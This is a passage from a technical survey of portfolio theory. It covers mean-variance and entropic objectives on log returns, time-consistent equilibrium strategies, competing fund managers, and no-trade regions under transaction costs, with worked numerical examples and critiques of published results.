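The limit therefore gives little help in deciding how much to explore, and the objective doesn't help much either. It averages over the random amounts before applying the exponential, so the penalty for exploring is the same for a cautious investor as for a Kelly investor. It also doesn't include the value of what she learns, so an investor who maximised it would explore as little as possible. She has to set the amount of exploration herself, by weighing its cost against the value of better estimates.

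## Mean-variance on log returns when the investor cannot bind her future choices

In the two-step example, the mean-variance investor planned to gamble after tails but then refused. An investor who trades a stock continuously can face a conflict like this at every moment. If she can bind her future choices, she follows the plan that is best today; otherwise, she needs a strategy that her later selves will also accept.

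### The plan she would commit to

If the stock has constant drift and volatility and the investor can trade it continuously, she can produce any pattern of final wealth she can afford. Economists call such a market complete. Wei and Xu therefore choose the best final wealth first and then work out the trades. Mi and colleagues do the same with range value-at-risk, which averages the quantiles between two levels. The method also works for variance.

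Write X for her log return over the whole horizon, m for its mean, and K for the final wealth that the Kelly rule would produce from one unit of money. A payment of one unit in a given outcome costs its probability times 1/K today, so her budget constraint is E[exp(X)/K] = 1. Raising X slightly in one outcome improves her score in proportion to 1 + γ(X − m) and costs money in proportion to exp(X)/K. At the best plan, the ratio of these two must be the same number η in every outcome:

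1 + γ(X − m) = η exp(X)/K.

Now average both sides over all outcomes. The left side averages to 1, and the right side to η because of the budget, so η = 1. For negative γ this gives

exp(X) = K × (1 − |γ|(X − m)).

The condition is also sufficient, because the score is concave in X and the affordable choices of X form a convex set.

Since exp(X) and K are positive, the bracket must be positive, so the investor's log return X always stays below its mean m plus 1/|γ|, however well the stock does. Her final wealth stays below about 2.72 times exp(m) at γ = −1, and below about 1.22 times exp(m) at γ = −5. She gives up large gains in exchange for protection against losses. At γ = −1, she has half of Kelly wealth when her log return is 0.5 above its mean, and twice Kelly wealth when it is 1 below.

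No constant holding can produce this pattern. Just before the end, she holds the following share of the Kelly position:

(1 − |γ|(X − m)) / (1 + |γ| − |γ|(X − m)).

If her log return equals its mean, her share is 1/(1 − γ), the same as the entropic investor's. It falls toward zero as she nears the cap and rises toward the full Kelly position after heavy losses. At earlier dates, her share is a weighted average of the shares she may hold at the end.

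The table shows the results of this plan for the stock with a Sharpe ratio of 0.25, at γ = −1. The scores are per year, in excess of interest.

| Horizon | Score, committed plan | Score, constant half Kelly | First holding, share of Kelly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.59% | 1.56% | 52% |
| 50 years | 1.69% | 1.56% | 57% |
| 200 years | 1.89% | 1.56% | 67% |

The ability to commit is worth 0.3 per cent of the investor's wealth over ten years, 6 per cent over fifty, and almost half over two hundred.

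As the horizon lengthens, the committed plan's yearly score approaches Kelly's full growth rate, 3.125 per cent above interest, for every negative γ. Suppose the investor holds the Kelly position until she has earned 90 per cent of the excess growth that Kelly expects over the whole horizon, then moves everything to the deposit. Over a long enough horizon she almost certainly reaches that target, so her mean is close to 90 per cent of Kelly's and her variance vanishes. The same argument works for 99 per cent. In the long run, the best precommitted mean-variance score is therefore the same for cautious and bold investors, whereas the best entropic score stays at 1/(1 − γ) of Kelly's excess growth.

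### Equilibrium against a momentary deviation

The committed investor has to sell after gains and buy after losses, but her later selves have no reason to do so. A past gain adds the same amount to her log-wealth under every remaining plan, so it no longer affects her choice. If she re-solves the problem with ten years left, she wants 52 per cent of the Kelly position, whatever she has gained or lost so far.

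Suleyman Basak and Georgy Chabakauri showed in 2010 how to find a strategy that an investor will keep to when her objective depends on the mean and variance of final wealth. They worked backwards from the final date, using the law of total variance to include the penalty for differences in expected final wealth between later branches. Tomas Björk and co-authors developed the idea into a general theory of games between a person's successive selves. Min Dai, Hanqing Jin, Steven Kou and Yuhong Xu then applied the approach to log returns in *A Dynamic Mean-Variance Analysis for Log Returns*.

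Dai, Dong and Jia (2021), in *Learning Equilibrium Mean-Variance Strategy*, define an equilibrium by a small deviation. Let f* be a strategy and J its score from time t onwards. Suppose the investor holds some other fraction v for a short time h and then returns to f*, and write J(v, h) for the resulting score. The strategy f* is an equilibrium if, at every date and in every state, and for every v,

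lim inf of (J − J(v, h))/h ≥ 0 as h shrinks to zero.

With constant drift and volatility, the calculation is short. Suppose her later selves will hold a constant fraction. Holding v for a time h adds (r + ve − v²σ²/2)h to her expected log return and v²σ²h to its variance, and it changes nothing that happens afterwards. She therefore maximises

ve − v²σ²/2 + (γ/2)v²σ²,

which gives v = e/((1 − γ)σ²). This is the entropic holding, 1/(1 − γ) times the Kelly position. An investor who can't commit thus ends up with the constant fraction that she would have chosen if constant fractions had been the only ones available.

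After a deviation, the later selves keep their rules in a closed-loop equilibrium and their actions in an open-loop equilibrium. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Open-loop equilibrium strategy for mean-variance portfolio selection*, study the open-loop kind for log returns and note that the existence of a closed-loop equilibrium does not guarantee that of an open-loop one. The distinction matters when later holdings depend on wealth, because a deviation then changes what the rules prescribe. A holding that depends only on the date and market conditions is an equilibrium of both kinds or of neither.

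The match with the entropic holding also requires that prices do not jump. Dai and colleagues derive the equilibrium for a stock that can jump and compare it numerically with the best holding under power utility. Suppose the stock has an expected excess return of 5 per cent and a volatility of 20 per cent between crashes, and loses 80 per cent of its value once in fifty years on average. At γ = −5, their formulas give holdings of 15 per cent for the mean-variance investor and 14 per cent for the entropic investor. The gap is small because both investors hold so little stock that a crash costs them only about an eighth of their wealth.

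### Log returns instead of wealth

When Basak and Chabakauri apply the equilibrium approach to final wealth in a model with constant coefficients, the amount invested in the stock doesn't depend on the investor's wealth. A millionaire and a student with the same risk parameter would buy the same number of shares, which Zhang and colleagues call economically unreasonable. Björk, Murgoci and Zhou tried to fix this in 2014 by letting risk aversion depend on current wealth, but Zhang and colleagues report the criticism that this can lead to negative wealth.

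With log returns, the equilibrium strategy invests a fraction of wealth, so richer people invest more money. Dai, Jin, Kou and Xu present this as the first of three rules of conventional investment wisdom that their model obeys. The second is that people with longer horizons should hold a larger share in stocks, and the third is that long-term investors should not short-sell major indices that return more than the safe rate. They argue that Basak and Chabakauri's strategy breaks the first rule, Merton's power-utility strategy with constant coefficients breaks the second, and the strategy of Björk and co-authors breaks the third.

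The argument is persuasive against mean-variance on wealth but much weaker against power utility. With constant coefficients, the equilibrium strategy for log returns invests the same fraction of wealth in the stock at every horizon, so it violates the second rule just as Merton's strategy does. Both strategies satisfy the rule once expected returns change over time and the stock tends to fall when its expected return rises. The three rules therefore give no reason to prefer mean-variance on log returns to the entropic objective. *A preference foundation for log mean-variance criteria in portfolio choice problems* instead derives log mean-variance criteria from assumptions about how a person ranks deterministic sequences of wealth.

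Dai and colleagues also want an automated adviser to find a client's γ with one question. It shows her an index with an expected return of 5.8 per cent and a volatility of 26 per cent, and a safe rate of 1.7 per cent, and asks what yearly return she is aiming for. Let G be her target as a proportion of Kelly's growth rate, both in excess of interest. In a market with constant coefficients, the share of the Kelly position that delivers this target is

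1/(1 − γ) = 1 − √(1 − G).

A target of 2.24 per cent gives γ = −3.

The method is simple, but its result depends heavily on the growth target, which clients may not understand. Raising the target to 2.5 per cent halves the risk aversion, to γ = −1.5. A target of 3 per cent has no solution, because even the Kelly rule grows at only 2.94 per cent. Many clients would ask for more than 2.94 per cent after seeing an index return of 5.8 per cent, but the index figure is an expected simple return, while the target is a growth rate.

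### The difference between the hedging terms

When expected returns depend on a factor x, the mean-variance and entropic holdings differ even without jumps. As shown in the previous section, the entropic holding is a fractional Kelly part plus a hedging term that depends on the factor's volatility ν, its correlation ρ with the stock, and the slope φ′ of the value function. The mean-variance holding has the same form.

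Let h(t, x) be the log return that the investor expects to earn from time t to the end if she follows the equilibrium strategy. Over the next instant, her holding f affects the mean of her total log return by fe − f²σ²/2 per year. By the law of total variance, it affects the variance only through the sum of today's log return and the change in h, whose variance per year is

f²σ² + 2fρσνh′ + ν²h′².

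The remaining part, the average variance that later selves will face, doesn't depend on f. Maximising the mean plus γ/2 times this variance gives

f = e/((1 − γ)σ²) + γρνh′/((1 − γ)σ).

The entropic investor differs from the mean-variance investor only in having φ′ in place of h′. With a finite horizon, φ is the entropic utility of the remaining log return, which is its expected value minus a penalty for risk. The mean-variance investor hedges changes in expected growth. The entropic investor also accounts for the extra risk she will take when prospects improve, so she values an improvement at less than the growth it adds.

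To find h, the mean-variance investor needs her expected growth under her own strategy. It is Kelly's growth rate less the growth gap, which here equals

γ²(e/σ + ρνh′)² / (2(1 − γ)²).

Adding up expected growth until the final date gives an equation for h:

∂h/∂t + mh′ + ν²h″/2 + r + (e/σ)²/2 − γ²(e/σ + ρνh′)²/(2(1 − γ)²) = 0,

where m is now the factor's drift and h is zero at the end.

### A closed form when the Sharpe ratio reverts to its mean

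Dai, Dong and Jia solve this equation for a stock whose Sharpe ratio is itself the factor, so that e = σx. The factor follows

dx = κ(x̄ − x) dt + ν dZ,

where x̄ is its average and κ the speed at which it returns there. Their investor adds random variation to her holding in order to learn. With that exploration set to zero, h is quadratic in x and its slope is h′ = a₂x + a₁. Write τ for the time left and E for exp(Cτ). Then

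a₂ = q(E² − 1)/N,

a₁ = κx̄q(E − 1)²/(CN),

with N = (C + b)(E² − 1) + 2C and C = √(b² + pq).

The slope φ′ of the entropic investor has the same form with other constants. In the table, k stands for γ²/(1 − γ)².

| | q | b | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-variance | 1 − k | κ + kρν | kρ²ν² |
| Entropic | 1/(1 − γ) | κ − γρν/(1 − γ) | −γν²(1 + γρ²/(1 − γ)) |

(The corresponding equation in *Robo-Advising* has the wrong sign on its quadratic term.)

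The two values of q are the fractions of Kelly's excess growth that an investor keeps before and after the risk charge. An investor who holds a share c = 1/(1 − γ) of the Kelly position keeps 2c − c² = 1 − k before the charge and c after it. Over short horizons, the mean-variance hedging term is therefore 2 − c times the entropic one. This ratio is close to one for investors near Kelly and close to two for very cautious ones.

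Dai, Dong and Jia take their parameters from Jessica Wachter's 2002 study of American shares: a volatility of 15 per cent, x̄ = 0.273, κ = 0.27, ν = 0.065 and ρ = −0.93. At γ = −3 and an average Sharpe ratio, an investor who didn't hedge would hold 45.5 per cent of her wealth in the stock. The formulas give these holdings:

| Years left | Mean-variance equilibrium | Entropic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 47% |
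| 10 | 60% | 54% |
| 30 | 62% | 55% |

Both investors hold more when they have longer to go, which matches the conventional advice. The difference between the columns matters little in practice. With ten years left, an entropic investor who held the mean-variance fraction would lower her score by about 0.015 percentage points a year, far less than a poor estimate of x could.

Dai and colleagues add random switches between a bull and a bear market. Expected growth in each then depends on expected growth in the other, so the equations have to be solved together. With a negative ρ, the investor holds more in the bull market and less in the bear market than she would without switching.

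### An equilibrium without an objective

The main objection to equilibrium strategies, already raised in Vigna's comparison, is that they aren't optimal under the investor's original objective. For this reason, *Time-consistency in the mean-variance problem* (2023), which studies mean-variance on wealth, doesn't count them as time-consistent, even though backward induction finds them.

An alternative is to enlarge the state. The investor imagines a population of people in her position and tracks the distribution of their wealth, which changes deterministically. Variance is then a property of the current state, so backward induction gives the optimal policy. This describes a planner responsible for many separate accounts quite well. But a single investor who has just lost money has only her own history, and she would have to care about how she might have fared in other possible histories.

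With constant drift and volatility and no jumps, the objection to the log-return equilibrium is weak. The equilibrium loses only 0.3 per cent of wealth over ten years compared with commitment, and it maximises the familiar entropic objective. When a factor drives returns, the equilibrium maximises a less natural objective, the expected log return plus γ/2 times the accumulated variance of ln W + h, where h is a fixed function. Since h comes from the equilibrium strategy, the investor can't write down this objective until she has solved the problem, and the objective changes whenever the market's parameters do.

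The lack of an independent objective also makes equilibria harder to compute. Reinforcement learning usually relies on a theorem that each update improves the current rule. Dai, Dong and Jia have no such theorem for an equilibrium, because an update need not raise the score. They prove instead that their updates converge if the starting rule is close enough to the equilibrium, or from a wider range of starting rules if the parameters satisfy a further condition.

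In their simulations with a one-year horizon and γ = −2, the average of five learned rules differed from the true equilibrium by 0.35 per cent. The error was 2.7 per cent when the investor observed the Sharpe ratio with noise. The algorithm performed well, but each of the five runs used 50,000 simulated years of daily prices, more data than any real investor will have.

### Exponential utility with a variance penalty

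Cao and colleagues look for an equilibrium under their combined objective, exponential utility with parameter ζ minus a variance penalty. Let X now stand for the log return still to come, and let the penalty be w/2 times its variance, with w positive. In a market with constant coefficients, the momentary-deviation argument gives the holding as a share of the Kelly position:

M / ((1 + ζ)M + w), where M = E[exp(−ζX)].

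Without the variance penalty, this is the entropic share for γ = −ζ. As ζ approaches zero, M approaches one and the share becomes 1/(1 + w), which is the mean-variance equilibrium share for γ = −w.

Between these extremes, the holding depends on the horizon even when the market never changes. An investor with many years ahead expects a large X, so M is small and the variance penalty dominates. For the stock with a Sharpe ratio of 0.25, with ζ = w = 1 and a zero interest rate, she holds 26 per cent of the Kelly position with fifty years to go and 33 per cent just before the end. The conventional rule is the reverse, to hold more stock when the horizon is longer. Cao and colleagues find the same slight upward trend numerically when the factor is independent of the stock.

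The riskless interest rate also affects the holding. If interest is 3 per cent and the excess return is unchanged, the investor holds only 11 per cent of the Kelly position with fifty years to go. The deposit adds a sure amount to her log-wealth, which would not affect her choice under the entropic or mean-variance objective, but here it reduces M. Because Cao and colleagues allow w to change with the date, an investor could choose it to offset this effect, but she would need a new schedule for every interest rate.

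They prove that an equilibrium exists if the factor's noise is independent of the stock's (ρ = 0), or if the investor's holding must stay within fixed bounds. For other cases, they show that a strategy of the same form as the ρ = 0 solution is nearly an equilibrium, because the most an investor could gain by a momentary deviation is of order ρ². Halving the correlation thus cuts this gain to about a quarter. The result is useful for factors that are only weakly related to share prices, but with Wachter's estimate of ρ = −0.93, ρ² is 0.86, and the result offers little assurance.

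### Competing fund managers

The two objectives again give the same result when fund managers compete in a market with constant coefficients. Guan, Hu and Liang (2025), in *N-Player and Mean Field Games Among Fund Managers Considering Excess Logarithmic Returns*, let each manager invest in a deposit, a public risky asset such as an index fund, and a private risky asset that reflects her own speciality. She is judged by her excess log return, which is her log return minus a proportion α of the average log return of all managers. One version of the model applies exponential utility to this excess log return, and the other applies a mean-variance criterion. In both versions, the equilibrium holdings are constant fractions of wealth. The excess log return is then normal, so the condition for a manager's best holding is the same in both versions for a given γ.

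The effect of competition is easiest to see with many identical managers whose private assets are independent of the public one. Each manager then holds

1/(1 − γ(1 − α))

times the Kelly position in the public asset. At γ = −1, this is one half if the managers ignore each other, two thirds at α = 0.5, and the full Kelly position at α = 1. A manager whose rivals all hold the index takes a risk by not holding it, so she behaves towards the index as if her γ were closer to zero. Her private asset offers no such protection, because her rivals don't own it, and with many managers she keeps the ordinary share of 1/(1 − γ) there.

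Guan and colleagues describe their parameter δ as risk aversion and say that a higher value makes a manager more cautious. But in their formulas δ corresponds to 1/|γ|, so a higher δ leads to larger risky positions. At α = 1, even a very cautious manager takes the full Kelly risk in the index. This keeps her safe relative to her rivals but leaves her clients to bear the whole of a market fall.

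## Rebalancing with trading costs

Keeping a constant fraction of wealth in a stock requires continual trading. An investor who wants 62.5 per cent in the stock, as in the earlier example with γ = −1, has to sell a little after every rise and buy a little after every fall. In continuous time, these trades add up to an infinite amount over any period. Mayerhofer (2024), in *Asymptotic methods for transaction costs*, warns that even a small cost per trade may then bankrupt her immediately. She does better to trade only when the fraction has drifted too far. The range in which she does not trade is called the no-trade region.

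### How wide the region should be

Suppose the stock has constant drift and volatility, and selling it costs a proportion ε of the amount sold. Let f* be the best fraction of wealth to hold in the stock without trading costs. The investor trades just enough to keep her fraction within a distance a of f*, which exposes her to two losses.

The first loss comes from holding the wrong fraction. An error of δ lowers her yearly score by (1 − γ)σ²δ²/2. If the region is narrow, the fraction is about equally likely to be anywhere in it, so δ² averages a²/3 and the average yearly loss is (1 − γ)σ²a²/6.

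The second is the cost of trading. Price moves give the fraction a volatility of σf*(1 − f*). To stay inside the region, she has to sell σ²f*²(1 − f*)²/(4a) of her wealth a year, and she pays ε times that amount in trading costs.

The first loss grows with a² and the second shrinks as 1/a. Their sum is smallest where

a³ = 3ε f*²(1 − f*)² / (4(1 − γ)).

Gerhold, Guasoni and colleagues (2011), in *Transaction Costs, Trading Volume, and the Liquidity Premium*, solve the problem exactly for the long-run entropic objective and obtain this expression as the leading term for small ε. They also find that the region is exactly symmetric around f* if the investor values the stock at the buying price at the lower edge and the selling price at the upper edge.

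For γ = −1 and a cost of 1 per cent, a is 5.9 percentage points, so the investor lets her holding vary between 56.6 and 68.4 per cent. She trades about 1.9 per cent of her wealth a year, and costs lower her yearly score from 1.563 to 1.549 per cent. Because a varies with the cube root of the cost, the region stays fairly wide even when trading is cheap. At a cost of 0.01 per cent, a is still 1.3 percentage points.

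The investor with γ = −0.25 never has to trade, because her best holding is 100 per cent and price moves don't change that fraction when she owns nothing else. But costs rise quickly with leverage. At γ = 1/2, where the best holding is 250 per cent, the same formula gives a loss of about 0.35 percentage points a year.

At the best width of the no-trade region, the cost of trading is exactly twice the loss from holding the wrong fraction. *The General Structure of Optimal Investment and Consumption with Small Transaction Costs* (2013) shows that this ratio holds for small costs, whatever the investor's preferences and however prices and costs move. The paper extends its results to mean-variance portfolio selection and the Kelly criterion, so all three objectives have a no-trade region.

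The horizon also matters little. Gerhold and colleagues find that their long-run rule is nearly optimal for typical parameters even when only two years remain. *Portfolio Choice with Transaction Costs* (2012) proves that the horizon has only a second-order effect.

Nobody can carry out the exact rule, because it requires infinitely many tiny trades at the edges. Mayerhofer compares it with a rule that jumps back to f* whenever the fraction reaches an edge. For a given region, jumping halves the average squared error but doubles the amount traded. The best region for the jumping rule is therefore about 59 per cent wider, and with that region the total loss is 26 per cent higher than under the exact rule. For the investor with γ = −1, the loss rises from 0.014 to 0.018 percentage points a year, so the practical rule is good enough.

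### A Bellman equation with costs

These formulas require small costs and continuous trading. Pitera and Stettner's model, circulated in 2022 and published in *Mathematical Finance* in 2023, requires neither. The investor trades several assets at fixed dates, without borrowing or selling short. The assets' log returns are independent from one period to the next and always have the same joint distribution. Each trade costs a fixed proportion of the amount traded, and this proportion may differ between assets and between purchases and sales.

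Her best trade at any date depends only on her mix f, the fractions of wealth in each asset. Suppose she trades from f to a new mix f′. Write s(f, f′) for the share of her wealth that remains after costs, X(f′) for the log return of the new mix over the coming period, and f″ for the mix that she ends up with after prices have moved. The Bellman equation is

λ + v(f) = max over f′ of { ln s(f, f′) + μ^γ(X(f′) + v(f″)) }.

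As before, λ is the best long-run score per period, and v(f) is the value of starting from f, measured in log-wealth. The cost term is outside the entropic utility because the investor knows the cost when she trades.

Pitera and Stettner solve the equation by iteration, starting with v equal to zero. The right side is then the best score with one period left. Using that result as the new v gives the best score with two periods left, and so on. After a few rounds the shape of v stops changing, and each further round adds the same amount, λ, at every mix. In any round, the smallest and largest increases over all mixes bound λ from below and above, so the investor knows how accurate her answer is.

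### Two assets that both lose money

In the first example, two kinds of period occur with equal probability. In one, asset 1 is multiplied by 1.5 and asset 2 by 0.5. In the other, the factors are 0.6 and 1.8. One period of each kind multiplies either asset by 0.9, so an investor who holds only one of them loses about 5 per cent per period in the long run. An investor who restores an even split every period multiplies her wealth by 1 in the first kind of period and by 1.2 in the second, so her average log growth rate is 0.0912 per period.

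Without costs, the Kelly investor holds this even split. At γ = −0.5, the entropic investor holds 53 per cent in asset 1, the less volatile asset. She gives up 0.5 per cent of the mean growth and reduces the standard deviation by a third, from 0.091 to 0.061. The mean-variance objective on log-wealth also gives 53 per cent.

The costs in the example are very high. An investor who sells asset 1 to buy asset 2 pays 20 per cent on both the sale and the purchase, and 10 per cent on each when trading the other way. Starting from an even split of 1 unit of wealth, the first kind of period leaves 0.75 in asset 1 and 0.25 in asset 2, and restoring the even split costs 0.10. The second kind leaves 0.3 and 0.9, and restoring the split costs 0.06. Wealth is therefore multiplied by 0.90 or 1.14, and the growth rate is only 0.013.

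The entropic investor who solves the Bellman equation trades less. With one period left, she would not trade if asset 1 made up between 40 and 80 per cent of her portfolio. After eight rounds, Pitera and Stettner find a no-trade region from about 38 to 75 per cent. Outside the region, she trades only enough to reach the nearest edge.

Suppose she starts with a 75 per cent weight in asset 1. If asset 2 then does well, the weight falls to 50 per cent and she does not trade. If asset 2 does well again, the weight falls to 25 per cent and she buys enough of asset 1 to raise it to 38 per cent. In the long run she trades in half of all periods.

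Pitera and Stettner simulated 20,000 histories of 250 periods. They approximated the Kelly investor by setting γ = −0.0005, and chose the constant proportion that gave the highest final wealth on a single simulated history of 5,000 periods.

| Strategy | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean-variance score | Entropic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold asset 1 | −0.053 | 0.029 | −0.106 | −0.101 |
| Hold asset 2 | −0.053 | 0.041 | −0.156 | −0.146 |
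| Constant proportion | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Entropic, γ = −0.5 | 0.049 | 0.009 | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| Near-Kelly | 0.050 | 0.012 | 0.042 | 0.043 |

The standard deviations are those of the average growth rate over 250 periods. The mean-variance score uses the variance per period, which is 250 times the square of this standard deviation. For the entropic rule this is 250 × 0.009² = 0.020, so the score is 0.049 − 0.25 × 0.020 = 0.044.

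The entropic rule's mean is about 2 per cent lower than the near-Kelly rule's. Its standard deviation is about 25 per cent lower in Pitera and Stettner's table, so its variance is about 44 per cent lower. They describe the 25 per cent as a reduction in variance, which understates the benefit.

Some of the simulated figures look too low. An even split grows by 0.013 per period after costs, as calculated above, so the best constant proportion should grow at least that fast, but its simulated growth rate is only 0.005. The entropic rule can also be checked without simulation. Its edges are at 38 and 75 per cent, and once the investor has reached one of them, her weight in asset 1 after trading is always 38, 50, 65 or 75 per cent. These four positions give a growth rate of 0.051 and an entropic score of 0.047.

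The same method gives the Kelly investor a region from about 29 to 75 per cent, with a growth rate of 0.053 and an entropic score of 0.045 at γ = −0.5. Only the lower edge therefore differs noticeably between the two investors. The entropic investor buys back asset 1 earlier because she is less willing to hold the more volatile asset. The ranking of the strategies doesn't change, and the entropic rule still earns about four times as much as the even split.

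### Three assets and daily rebalancing

The second example is closer to an ordinary market. Three assets have normally distributed daily log returns with means of 0.15 to 0.25 per cent and standard deviations of 3.5 to 4.9 per cent. Each purchase or sale costs between 0.4 and 0.8 per cent, and γ is −5.

The rival strategy rebalances daily to fixed weights of 37 per cent in asset 1, 40 per cent in asset 2 and 23 per cent in asset 3. These Markowitz weights maximise the weighted average of the mean log returns plus γ/2 times the corresponding variance. The preprint prints this as a minimisation, but the weights solve the maximisation. The log return of a mix differs slightly from the weighted average of the assets' log returns, and correcting for this changes the weights to about 38, 39 and 23 per cent.

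| Strategy | Mean | Standard deviation | Entropic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markowitz weights, without costs (calculated) | 0.0027 | 0.0012 | 0.00173 |
| Markowitz weights, with costs | 0.0024 | 0.0012 | 0.00143 |
| Entropic rule, with costs | 0.0026 | 0.0013 | 0.00151 |

Trading costs lower the score of daily rebalancing by 0.0003 a day. The entropic rule recovers about a quarter of that, or 0.00008 a day, which adds up to about 2 per cent of wealth over 250 trading days. In a simulated history of 5,000 days, the entropic investor traded on 176 days (3.5 per cent), while the daily rebalancer traded almost every day.

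Daily rebalancing is a weak benchmark, though. Few managers would pay up to 0.8 per cent per trade to correct every small deviation, and a simple rule such as rebalancing once a month might close much of the gap. The example therefore shows the value of trading less often more clearly than the value of the entropic objective. In both of Pitera and Stettner's examples, the mean-variance score ranks the actively traded strategies in the same order as the entropic score. But the entropic objective has a Bellman equation, which the mean-variance objective lacks, and the investor can use it to calculate when to trade.

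### Errors in simulated exponential averages

For an investor who buys one asset and holds it, we can calculate the entropic score exactly and compare it with the simulation:

| Asset held | γ | Exact score | Simulated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-asset market, asset 1 | −0.5 | −0.105 | −0.101 |
| Two-asset market, asset 2 | −0.5 | −0.154 | −0.146 |
| Three-asset market, asset 1 | −5 | −0.0035 | −0.0056 |
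| Three-asset market, asset 2 | −5 | −0.0015 | −0.0015 |
| Three-asset market, asset 3 | −5 | −0.0020 | −0.0019 |

In the two-asset market, the simulated scores are too high because the simulation misses the worst histories. The exact score of asset 2 depends mainly on histories in which the asset's value halves in about 164 of the 250 periods. The chance of at least 164 halvings is about one in two million, so 20,000 simulated histories will almost certainly include no such history.

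For asset 1 in the three-asset market, the error is in the opposite direction and much larger. The exact score is the mean of 0.0025 minus 2.5 times the variance of 0.0024, or −0.0035. It depends mainly on histories about 3.9 standard deviations below the mean, and a sample of 20,000 contains, on average, only one that bad or worse. To produce the published score of −0.0056, the sample would need a history more than 5 standard deviations below the mean. A sample of this size has about a 1 in 400 chance of containing one, so the published score reflects either a very unlucky sample or a calculation error.

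The mean-variance score from the same simulation is −0.0036, which is almost right. Variance is easier to estimate by simulation because every history contributes to it and a single extreme one rarely dominates. The exponential averages are more reliable for the traded portfolios because these are less risky. In the three-asset market, the sampling error of their scores is about 0.00002, and the gap between the two strategies is 0.00008. An investor can also avoid sampling error by getting her score from λ, which the repeated calculation gives without simulation.

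### Trading at random times

For risk-seeking investors (positive γ), Pitera and Stettner's existence proof relies only on finite means and finite entropic utilities of the log returns. For cautious investors (negative γ), the same conditions give a weaker result, a sequence of linked equations with a different v for each period, which they obtain from the discounted problem. To get a single equation, they add a mixing condition, which requires that two investors who start with different mixes, each holding some of every asset, have overlapping sets of likely mixes one period later.

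The paper's two-asset example violates this condition. Each starting mix can lead to only two mixes, and two different starting mixes usually have no possible outcomes in common. The calculation converges quickly in this example, but the theorem for negative γ doesn't guarantee that.

In August 2026, Jelito and Stettner proved that the single equation has a solution without any mixing condition. Their proof multiplies the investor's wealth by exp(v(f)) to convert each portfolio into an equivalent amount of money. The equivalent amount of two merged accounts is at least the sum of their separate amounts, because the investor can offset purchases in one against sales in the other and save trading costs. One round of the Bellman calculation preserves this property.

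It also keeps the differences in v within a fixed bound. If c is the highest cost rate, a good starting mix is worth at most (1 + c)/(1 − c) times as much as a bad one, or 1.5 times for a cost of 20 per cent, since the investor can always pay to trade from one to the other. The functions that satisfy these limits form a set to which Schauder's fixed-point theorem applies, so at least one of them keeps its shape from one round to the next and therefore solves the equation. This argument uses only the distribution of returns between two trading dates, so it also covers the two-asset example.

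If returns can also carry the investor's mix into any region of possible mixes, then for a solution of this kind there is exactly one best trade from every starting mix, and it changes continuously with that mix. Uniqueness requires some condition of this sort, because if two assets always move together and she can exchange them for free, it makes no difference which one she holds.

To show that v itself is unique up to a constant, Jelito and Stettner also assume that every asset has enough potential for growth that the investor always wants to own some of it. The assumption is strong when she trades often. For two assets with normal log returns and γ = 0, the variance of their relative return over one period must exceed a threshold set by trading costs and the difference in mean returns. In their numerical example, the variance is 0.15 and the threshold is 0.064. If the investor split the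 same period into 250 trading dates, the variance between dates would fall to 0.0006, but the cost part of the threshold would stay at about 0.004. Pitera and Stettner's three-asset market doesn't meet the condition either. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so v may still be unique in such markets.

In the main extension, opportunities to trade arrive at random, as they might in an illiquid market. The waiting times are independent of prices and of each other. Pitera and Stettner's model is the case in which every wait lasts one period. The investor maximises the entropic utility of her log-wealth at the nth opportunity, divided by the expected time until then.

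Under this choice, even a riskless deposit has an uncertain log return, because the date of the nth opportunity is random. If interest is 5 per cent a year and the waits are exponentially distributed with a mean of one year, a deposit scores ln(1.1)/2 = 4.77 per cent at γ = −2. The investor dislikes not knowing how long she will earn interest, a risk she would not face with a fixed horizon. Scores from this model are therefore not directly comparable with those for a fixed horizon.

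Jelito and Stettner also prove that the best score approaches Kelly's growth rate as γ rises to zero, and that the Kelly strategy is nearly optimal for an investor whose γ is close enough to zero. In *Discrete time risk sensitive portfolio optimization with consumption and proportional transaction costs*, Stettner (2005) had found that the Kelly strategy is nearly optimal for γ near zero when the investor also spends part of her wealth. The best trades also converge to Kelly's if the conditions for uniqueness hold and the squares of the largest log returns have a finite mean.

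The numerical example uses two negatively correlated assets with mean log returns of 0.15 and 0.12, trading costs of 0.05 per cent, and values of γ from −2 to 0. As γ becomes more negative, the investor holds less of asset 1, which has the higher mean and variance. The gap between the best score and the Kelly strategy's score closes as γ approaches zero.

The theorem gives no bound on how close to zero γ must be, which depends on how risky the Kelly portfolio is. With continuous trading in these two assets at no cost, a Kelly investor would hold 70 per cent in asset 1 and an investor with γ = −2 would hold 54 per cent. The Kelly portfolio would still score 0.141 at γ = −2, close to the best score of 0.147, because the assets offset much of each other's risk. But for the single stock considered earlier, the full Kelly position scored no better than the deposit at γ = −1. An investor can compare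 the two scores in her own market to check whether Kelly is a reasonable shortcut.

Random trading times are easier to compute with if they fall on a regular grid. Jelito and Stettner round each waiting time up to a multiple of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and prove that the best score converges to its value for the unrounded times as the grid gets finer. With exponential waits and γ = −2, the relative error was below 0.001 on a grid of 1/128 of the average wait.

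### Costs when expected returns change

With the independent returns assumed so far, only the current portfolio mix matters. If expected returns depend on economic factors, the investor also has to decide whether a change in those factors justifies the cost of trading. In *Risk sensitive asset management with transaction costs*, Bielecki and Pliska (2000) added a general cost structure to their factor model.

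Write x for the factors and φ(x, f) for the value, in log-wealth, of being at x with the mix f. A solution has to satisfy two inequalities. First, no trade may raise the value, so for every new mix f′,

φ(x, f) ≥ φ(x, f′) + ln s(f, f′).

Second, waiting cannot earn more than λ per unit of time, counting both the log return and the change in φ. In every situation, at least one of the two conditions must hold with equality. If the first does for some f′, the investor trades to that f′, and if the second does, she waits. Such a system is called a quasi-variational inequality. The no-trade region now moves with the factors, so the investor may trade because her forecast has changed even though her mix has not.

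*Risk sensitive asset management with transaction costs* accounts for a fixed fee per trade, which rules out the continuous trading at the edge of the no-trade region that is typical under proportional costs. Because even a tiny trade incurs the full fee, the investor waits longer and then makes a larger trade that takes her well inside the region.

*Risk-sensitive portfolio optimization with transaction costs*, by Bielecki, Chancelier and colleagues, solves such a problem numerically for a market with a randomly changing interest rate. They treat the problem as a game against an opponent and improve the trading rule step by step. Lleo and Runggaldier later also used a game, but without trading costs.

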